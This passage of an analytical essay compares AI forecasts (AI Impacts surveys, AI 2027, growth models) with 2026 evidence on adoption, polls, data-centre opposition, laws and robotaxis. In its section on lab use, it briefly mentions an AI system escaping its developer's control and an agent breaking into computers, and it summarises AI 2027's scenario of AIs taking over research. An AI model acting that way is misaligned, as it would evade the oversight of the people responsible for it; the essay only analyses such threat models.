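In the question about every task, respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The question did not specify whether a law limiting the size of AI training runs would count as a disruption. Such a law would delay the capability itself, so even a forecast of feasibility alone has to include an assumption about the law. By contrast, the American ban on supersonic flight over land left test flights legal, so engineers could still find out what was possible.

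AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 previously, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

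The surveys also contain a large and persistent puzzle. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 2016 figures below come partly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
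|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once a machine can do every task, it should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the survey's respondents really expected people to have such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

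The gap may partly reflect how long researchers expect regulation and reluctance to hold AI back. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists this among several possible explanations, since some respondents may have pictured actual adoption even though both questions in 2023 were worded to rule that out. But the questions also differed in other ways that could explain the gap. Only the question about tasks had the condition about scientific disruption, and respondents reached the question about all occupations after considering particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver.

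One set of answers counts against the adoption reading. When AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by scientific work with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Programmers and mathematicians don't need a licence or patients' trust, so respondents who were thinking about permission and trust would more likely have named judges, priests or doctors. The respondents seem to have been judging difficulty, or perhaps overrating their own field.

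The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Because such a trivial change in wording can move the date this much, subtracting one survey date from another is a poor way to measure a social delay.

### AI 2027 and its updates

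*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. Its main author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. In the story, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, after the job market for junior programmers has fallen into turmoil. The US government draws closer to the leading AI company because it fears losing to China. Later a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

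AI 2027 includes public opposition but gives it little power. The protest in its scenario changes almost nothing, and a handful of people make the important decision. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered public opposition and judged it weak, as the Segway's backers did with sidewalk law, so if they are wrong about voters, they underestimated them rather than overlooked them.

The AI Futures Project reported in a 2026 update that its biggest predictive error was about public salience, meaning how far people regard AI as an important issue. It had expected salience to rise, but the survey it had chosen showed no increase. The group suspects that the survey was a bad measure, because AI seems much more prominent to its members than it did a year earlier. That may be true, but a forecaster who changes the measure after seeing the result loses most of the benefit of having made a forecast.

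When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was no longer its main author's median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the project and that other members of the team had later ones. He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Journalists often left out these caveats. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said that the group had predicted fully autonomous coding by 2027 and was now "backpedaling". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group complained that several large newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most-likely year with its new median.

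The forecasters themselves introduced a more serious ambiguity in later updates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Readers could not tell whether the mid-2028 date allowed for a government intervening first.

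In its next update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supporting material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that in practice its members had not thought much about the matter and some had assumed the opposite. It said that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible".

For the simplest version of the group's model, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when the speed-up reached 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. None of the three numbers represents a law, but a law would affect the forecast by changing the doubling time. If a limit on computing power lengthened it from five months to ten,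 the wait would become about 42 months.

Demand enters one of the group's methods indirectly, through revenue. Besides the speed-up of programmers, the group extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on a common index of AI capability. Revenue depends on what customers choose to buy and what the law lets them buy, but the model uses it as a measure of AI capability. A rule that cut revenue by keeping AI out of hospitals would therefore appear in the model as slower technical progress.

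In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

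The same post urges an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies followed this advice, the superhuman researcher would not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would be untested rather than wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the milestone is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He also notes that collective action would lengthen all such timelines.

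The AI Futures Project has also published a scenario that includes government intervention, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. As with EIA's alternative cases, the ten-year difference shows how much one assumption matters but not how likely the governments are to act.

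Other writers state no condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says in its abstract that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years. This could mean that they will, or that they will unless someone prevents it. The abstract also recommends ways for policymakers to constrain the process, so its writers must think prevention is possible.

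### Forecasts of use

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks experts how widely people will use AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer a new set of questions every month or so. In the first rounds, the median expert expected generative AI to assist about 18% of American working hours in 2030, and driverless cars to provide about 20% of ride-hailing trips. To forecast driverless trips well, a panellist has to consider licences, accidents, prices and passengers' fears. These all go into a single number, so readers cannot tell whether regulation lowered the 20% forecast by one percentage point or thirty.

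In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander forecasts AI's capability separately from its use. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI does half of those jobs. This includes the time needed to release the system, overcome regulatory hurdles and train it for particular workplaces. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

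His main evidence is the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that to ten years because AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. This isn't a strong estimate, since it rests on one precedent and a rough adjustment, but critics can dispute the ten years without having to argue about 2034.

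### Where a rule enters a growth model

Economists have approached the same question by asking how fast output could grow if machines did most of the work. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. In the models that produce this result, a shortage of people no longer limits growth, because output is invested in more machines, which do more work and research and so raise output again.

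Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine objections, including regulation, to the idea that AI could make economic growth ten times faster. They found that none of the objections decisively ruled this out, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because it is uncertain how strictly governments would regulate AI. Treating regulation as a reason for lower confidence is honest, but it gives readers no idea how strict a rule would have to be to prevent that growth.

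A standard model of tasks can supply one. Suppose that output needs many different tasks, and that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The law reserves a share *b* of the tasks for people. Human labour *L* is spread evenly over those tasks, and machine labour *M* over the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is one half, output is

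Y = 1 / [(1 − b)² / M + b² / L]

As machines become more plentiful, the first term in the bracket shrinks toward zero and output approaches L / b². With no machines, people do every task and output is L. Machines can therefore multiply output by at most 1 / b². The limit is a fourfold increase if the law reserves half of all tasks for people, and a hundredfold increase if it reserves a tenth.

A hundredfold ceiling on output leaves room for a lot of explosive growth. An economy growing 30% a year would take almost 18 years to reach it, although growth would slow before then. A fourfold ceiling allows only about five years at that rate. In this model, regulated professions do eventually limit output, as objectors say, but they may not hold the economy back in the first decade.

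The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that workers displaced by machines can move into the reserved jobs. If licensing keeps them out, so that each reserved task has only its original workers, the hundredfold limit falls to tenfold. The second is the elasticity, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another. With workers free to move, reserving a tenth of tasks would limit output to ten times its old level at an elasticity of zero and a hundred thousand times at 0.8. At 1 or above, there would be no limit. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

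A rule that only raises costs has a much weaker effect. Suppose safety checks double the machine labour that each task needs. This has the same effect as halving *M*, so if machine labour is doubling every year, the rule causes a one-year delay. However, a rule that requires a person to approve each decision puts some human labour back into the task, which brings back something like the ceiling. Forecasters should therefore check which kind of rule legislators are writing.

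*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, can represent these effects separately. It combines a model of how computing power produces better AI, a model of which tasks that AI automates, and a growth model in which investors choose how much to spend. A limit on training would change the first part, and a ban on automating certain tasks would change the second. Because investment depends on expected returns, such a ban would also reduce spending on computing and so slow the development of AI. Users can test policies in an online version, but they have to choose the policies themselves, so the model can estimate a rule's effects but not how likely it is to be passed.

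### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Target | Date | Relevant wording | Regulation, opposition and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Set aside |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | The same | 50% by 2042 | What machines can do better and more cheaply | Outside the definition |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research | 2027, as a fast scenario | Protest, then a government committee | Modelled, as a story |
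| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | No clear condition | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project, later in 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | "as fast as is technically feasible" | Set aside |
| Lifland and colleagues | The same | Probably 2027 | "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" | Set aside |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Most AI research automated | Within a few years | "on track" | Not mentioned in the forecast |
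| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | AI-assisted working hours | 18% in 2030 | Actual use | Included but not separated |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI does half of knowledge work | 50% within ten years of AGI | "overcome regulatory hurdles" | Modelled, as a delay |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth about ten times faster | None | "regulatory hurdles" | Discussed as an objection |
| *GATE* | Economic effects of automation | Depends on the scenario | "policy interventions" | Chosen by the user |

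The early 2026 update comes closest to strict omission, because the forecasters had not settled the matter but their documents suggested they had. They found the mistake themselves and corrected it within months, which most of the nuclear forecasters did not do. The abstract with the phrase "on track" is a milder case, since the same paragraph discusses intervention.

This criticism does not apply to the surveys or the openly conditional forecasts, though both can still mislead. A reader who takes 2042 as the date when the technology will be in use overlooks Alexander's diffusion gap, which by his own figures is as likely as not to exceed ten years. A reader who shortens "2027, assuming no slowdown" to "2027" drops the condition that companies and governments let the research continue. That condition does not cover whether customers will want the result.

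A forecast can also have little practical use because the condition it assumes is so unlikely to hold. If a forecaster thought there was a 70% chance of a serious slowdown, a date that assumed no slowdown would describe the less likely outcome. The AI Futures Project argues that a forecast of what is technically feasible is more informative than one that tries to guess at various levels of slowdown. That is true for someone deciding whether to support a pause, who wants to know what happens without one, but a hospital planning its staff for 2032 needs a forecast that accounts for possible slowdowns.

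### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that widespread use of AI will lag far behind its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish AI methods, the applications that companies build from them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed, and they expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

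Narayanan, in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the sequence with software. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and people who write simple apps with the editor are its early adopters. Deeper changes come only when people reorganise their activities around the technology. He adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful, partly because a system that can do something may not do it reliably.

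They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect describes two of their examples. Hospital software that predicts conditions such as sepsis often fails in real use, and self-driving cars ran into far more unusual situations than their developers had anticipated. One widely installed sepsis tool, from the medical records company Epic, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in 2021.

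These examples are evidence that adoption is slow, but they are weak evidence about the effects of regulation or public taste. The sepsis tool failed because it did not detect sepsis. The Japanese panels would have called this a technical problem, and better technology could remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can discover such failures only by careful testing in real hospitals, which takes time however capable the model is. This seems right, but it suggests that the delay will shrink as systems become more reliable, whereas a delay caused by licensing law would remain until the law changed.

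*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal, since a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor choose unflattering measures of adoption. They had pointed out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it assisted at most a few per cent of working hours. Both figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the forecast is about habits or output.

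The objection about gradual change is logically correct but doesn't refute the essay's forecast. If transformation takes forty years, regulators and voters have that long to respond to it, whatever the technology is called. Alexander challenges the forecast more directly by suggesting that a sufficiently capable AI could organise its own diffusion. Earlier technologies needed human engineers and trainers to install them. GM seed spread quickly among American farmers partly because they needed no new machinery to plant it, and an AI system that could learn a job from existing documents would have a similar advantage.

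### Use inside the laboratories

The reply with the most recent evidence behind it is that an AI company faces almost none of the usual barriers when it uses its own model for its own research. It doesn't need a licence, customers or anyone else's trust. If AI can speed up AI research, capability can advance rapidly while hospitals and courts are still running pilot schemes.

AI companies already use AI extensively in their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its software in November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. Both figures come from the companies and measure activity, so they may greatly overstate useful results.

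METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating AI's effect on the pace of development at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers still controlled the process. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

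Some of the investigation's findings also support the other side. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, but overall progress had less than doubled. The two numbers don't cover quite the same period, and people overestimate their own productivity. Still, much of the individual gain seems not to become collective progress, even in a company with every reason to adopt the technology and nobody to forbid it. METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

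Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and keep their forecast, because they distinguished methods from adoption. A laboratory that doubles its pace produces better methods sooner, but it does not shorten a clinical trial or change a hospital's insurance policy. The laboratory evidence is therefore a strong argument against inferring slow technical progress from slow adoption, but only a weak one against expecting the economy to change slowly.

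The two sides disagree most about harm. Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. An AI agent could break into the computers of a company that never bought it, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could operate without a licence. Figures for working hours or hospital pilots therefore cannot settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and expect people and organisations to remain in control. Their opponents think the most important events could happen before most of the public has used the system involved.

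Social forces can affect laboratories too. Companies need investors and electricity, and governments could restrict training. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down, and several of them supported him.

### Competition between states

A government that restricts AI while a rival does not may fall behind in weapons and industry. This argument implies that regulation will be weak where the technology is most powerful. *AI 2027* relies on this argument. In its scenario, fear of China repeatedly pushes American officials towards faster AI development.

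International rivalry does not always protect a technology. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner even though its supporters warned of losing the market to Concorde. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the airliner promised prestige and exports, while governments may believe that AI will decide wars. An army is also a single buyer with a large budget, so it can adopt a technology that no consumer would buy.

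So the argument is strongest for research and military use, and much weaker for ordinary work. Fear of China gives the US government a reason to leave AI laboratories alone, but it won't persuade a hospital to buy a sepsis tool that misses patients or make a jury more forgiving when a driverless car kills someone. Rival governments can also come to fear the technology more than each other. *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on the United States and China doing so, though many of the people who wrote it had earlier imagined the two countries racing to build AI.

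## AI in use: adoption, public opinion, laws and pauses

By late 2026 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than a billion weekly users, while American towns were rejecting data centres, which house the computers that run such systems. Most of the AI forecasts had not accounted for how customers or local residents would respond.

### Demand

OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after the launch, and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each user is one person, that is about one in seven people on Earth. Growth has slowed. The number of users doubled three times in the 23 months to October 2025, then grew by half in the next eleven months. Some slowing was unavoidable, since three more doublings would exceed the world's population.

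Most of these people pay nothing, so their number shows only how many use AI when it is free. Revenue is a stricter test of demand. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2025 were too low on revenue but not on benchmarks, which suggests that the project underestimated demand from paying customers more than it underestimated AI capabilities.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI by about spring 2031. The survey counts a hairdresser and a bank equally, so the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI is probably higher. But a firm counts as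 a user even if its only use of AI is one employee drafting emails with a chatbot.

The Bureau's earlier question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and it yielded an adoption rate of about 10% in autumn 2025. If the two series are joined, the change in wording looks like a leap in adoption. When the Bureau asked firms in early 2024 why they had no plans to use AI, most said it did not apply to their business. That is a judgement about usefulness, which better products could change without any change in the law.

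Some AI products have failed with customers. In 2024 Humane began selling the AI Pin, a small screenless computer that clipped to clothing and answered spoken questions. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. The New York Times reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year and had about 10,000 orders by June. According to The Verge, customers returned more pins that summer than they bought. In February 2025 HP bought most of the company's assets, and the pins stopped working. Reviewers had found the device slow and often wrong, and its buyers already owned phones that could run ChatGPT. Customers were rejecting a bad way of using AI, so the pin's failure is weak evidence about whether they wanted AI.

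Microsoft's Recall, a feature that took regular screenshots so that users could search their past activity, is a less clear case because Microsoft changed it before users had a chance to refuse it. After security researchers objected in 2024, Microsoft postponed its general release and made the feature optional.

### What the polls measure

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, the reverse, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release. Concern then stayed level while ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold, so this poll would have been a poor predictor of use, as polls on GM food were.

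Opinion on data centres changed much faster. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose one near where they live. A year earlier they had been roughly evenly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Gallup found seven in ten opposed in May, and 76% of voters gave the same answer in NBC's exit poll in November. The three polls used different wordings and samples, so their agreement makes the finding more credible.

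These questions are about a particular building nearby, whereas Pew asked about a technology in general. People who are relaxed about chatbots may still object to a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or water. Someone who fears AI may live far from any proposed site and so never have a decision to influence.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Many data centres are being built in all three states. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that rules for data centres were not on most ballots, but that the winning candidates for governor had taken a hard line on data centres.

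Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, but voters in such polls can call any number of issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that more than half of voters considered them a major factor, though not their top issue. Another CBS News analysis of the exit polls (2026) attributes the election result mainly to the cost of living and disapproval of President Trump.

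Advertising may have made the issue more prominent. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them hostile, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records in favour of accelerating AI. Judging whether those records contributed to the losses requires a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans had such records, an average of 12 in every 15 losers would have them even if AI had no effect on the vote.

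The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because they let people vote on data centres separately from Trump and inflation. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres have passed, according to a count by the news site Semafor, reported by IBTimes Australia. Such measures tend to appear where opponents are already organised, so they don't show how a typical town would vote.

AI companies and their investors expected their political spending to make politicians afraid of opposing the industry. Their main super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) was Leading the Future, set up in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The two largest networks of AI super PACs, one of which favours stricter rules, put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went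 Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

The industry's money had some effect. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom the industry opposed, lost a House primary. But a Republican senator in South Carolina lost even though a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to save her and Trump had won the state by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

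Investors also seem to have underestimated the opposition. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost about 9% of its market value the day after the vote. Share prices mostly respond to news, so the fall suggests that the result surprised investors. This inference is uncertain, because a Democratic Congress could hurt these companies in other ways, and AI shares had already been falling in October.

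### Counting the data centres that opponents stopped

Three organisations count the American data centre projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ a lot. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, which its researchers find by surveying officials, regulatory filings and local media. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports the third count, from the climate company Relae. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures.

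| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via Tom's Hardware | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, via Johnson | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
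| Heatmap News | January to early October | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's figure for July to September is twice Relae's. Heatmap says its total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A few huge projects can also dominate any total in dollars. Relae's 16 projects averaged $4 billion each, against $1.7 billion for Data Center Watch's 75, so the number of projects is a steadier measure of the trend. Relae's count rose to 16 from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

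The trend before that is less clear. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter of 2026 came close to its $156 billion for all of 2025. The total then fell by almost half in the second quarter. Active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware later gave 843. Data Center Watch sells its list of projects instead of publishing it, so few outsiders can check whether the second-quarter drop was real or whether its researchers changed what they counted as a delay.

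The cause of a cancellation is clearest when a public body made the decision. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, which they may have done because neighbours objected, or because they lost a customer or couldn't get a grid connection.

Heatmap estimates that about half of the data center projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. The share of all projects cancelled this way must be lower, since some meet no backlash. Figures from Pennsylvania are a better guide to the overall effect because they cover all planned projects, not just contested ones. Opposition there halted or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects, according to UA.News' *More than a quarter of data center projects in Pennsylvania halted*.

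### How much capacity opposition removes

Comparing the $260 billion with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026 would overstate how much of the boom opponents stopped. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and some will build elsewhere. Other projects might never have gone ahead, so the industry loses little if they are refused. In Texas, applicants have asked the grid operator to connect 474 gigawatts (GW) of large new loads, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chairman of the state's utility commission as saying that much of it "will not actually come here."

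Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) tries to allow for this. Developers have announced 300 GW of American data centres for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad, a consultancy, expects them to complete 121 GW. Only 16% of the expected capacity still needs approval. A new permit pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Slow construction causes far more delay, pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027–28 past its planned year.

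ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) forecasts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. The firm thinks the 70 GW already being built will mostly go ahead, but the 276 GW still in planning is at risk. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned capacity. These claims are partly compatible, because capacity at risk may still be built, and a six-month ban can affect a project without stopping it. If construction does not slow sharply in 2027, ABI will have overcorrected.

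Shortages make it harder to tell how far public opposition is delaying data centres. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide that year could be late, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) listed power constraints and scarce grid equipment as causes alongside opposition. Demand for data centres has not weakened. Customers leased a record 18 GW of capacity worldwide between July and September, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026).

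### The Texas pause

In November 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called his state the "epicenter of AI development." By June 2026 he was campaigning to keep data centres out of rural neighbourhoods. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused new approvals until the audit was complete. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

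Environmental groups found that some construction permits were still going through after the permit pause began, and the agency had to shut down its automated filing system and ask for paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted on her campaign website that he would probably lift the moratorium on 4 November, the day after the election. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that his office told the agency on 13 November, nine days after her predicted date, that the grid operator had finished gathering information on local effects, and that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. David Blackmon, an energy commentator, says in *Abbott’s Data Center Panic Ended Right On Cue* that he also predicted in September that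 the pause would end soon after the vote, whoever won.

Both got it right by asking what the governor wanted from the pause. Someone who took the announcement literally would have expected permits to wait for the audit reports, due on 10 December. The August pause on grid approvals remained in place pending those reports. Hinojosa, who has different voters to satisfy, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes permanent protections, so the same kind of forecast may fail next time.

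### Laws on AI and laws on buildings

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law on AI. It bans a few uses and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review. They were delayed because the technical standards that companies needed were late and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for European firms. A forecast that used the Act's original timetable to predict when the rules would slow adoption would have been at least 16 months too early.

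American states have passed narrower laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some disasters. In 2025, he signed one that requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 and the next year delayed its start by five months.

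The federal government has mostly resisted limits on AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, so President Trump ordered his Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside audits, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. Sweeping federal regulation is unlikely soon, even with a Democratic Congress, according to Time, as cited by IBTimes Australia.

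The toughest American restrictions on AI in 2026 therefore concerned land and electricity. In July New York State paused permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban. ABI Research counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centres during the year. Some acted before any developer had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A forecaster who tracked only laws regulating AI models would have missed most of these restrictions.

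New rules on who pays for grid capacity may outlast the bans. From January 2027, Virginia will require large electricity users to commit to 14 years of grid capacity and provide up to $1.5 million per megawatt as security, so a 500-megawatt data centre could have to put up $750 million. Rystad expects such rules to burden speculative projects most.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis need permits, their accidents go on public record, and passengers pay for each trip, so regulation, public opposition and consumer preference can all be measured. The early forecasts were far too high. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's trips within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

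Regulation explains little of those misses. Arizona allowed driverless cars early, and Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The service stayed small for years even though the law allowed it and passengers could book it, so the main obstacles must have been the technology and its cost.

Permits mattered more once self-driving cars worked. In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Driverless taxi service still grew. Waymo kept its permits and went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to about 400,000 in February 2026.

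Passengers have been willing to pay extra for driverless taxis. Obi, a firm that compares fares, found in 2025 that a Waymo ride in San Francisco averaged about $20, compared with about $16 for an Uber. In an American Automobile Association survey that year, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Both can be true because a taxi company needs only the minority who are willing, and San Francisco may have more of them than most cities. Nobody yet knows how many Americans would take a driverless taxi if one were available everywhere.

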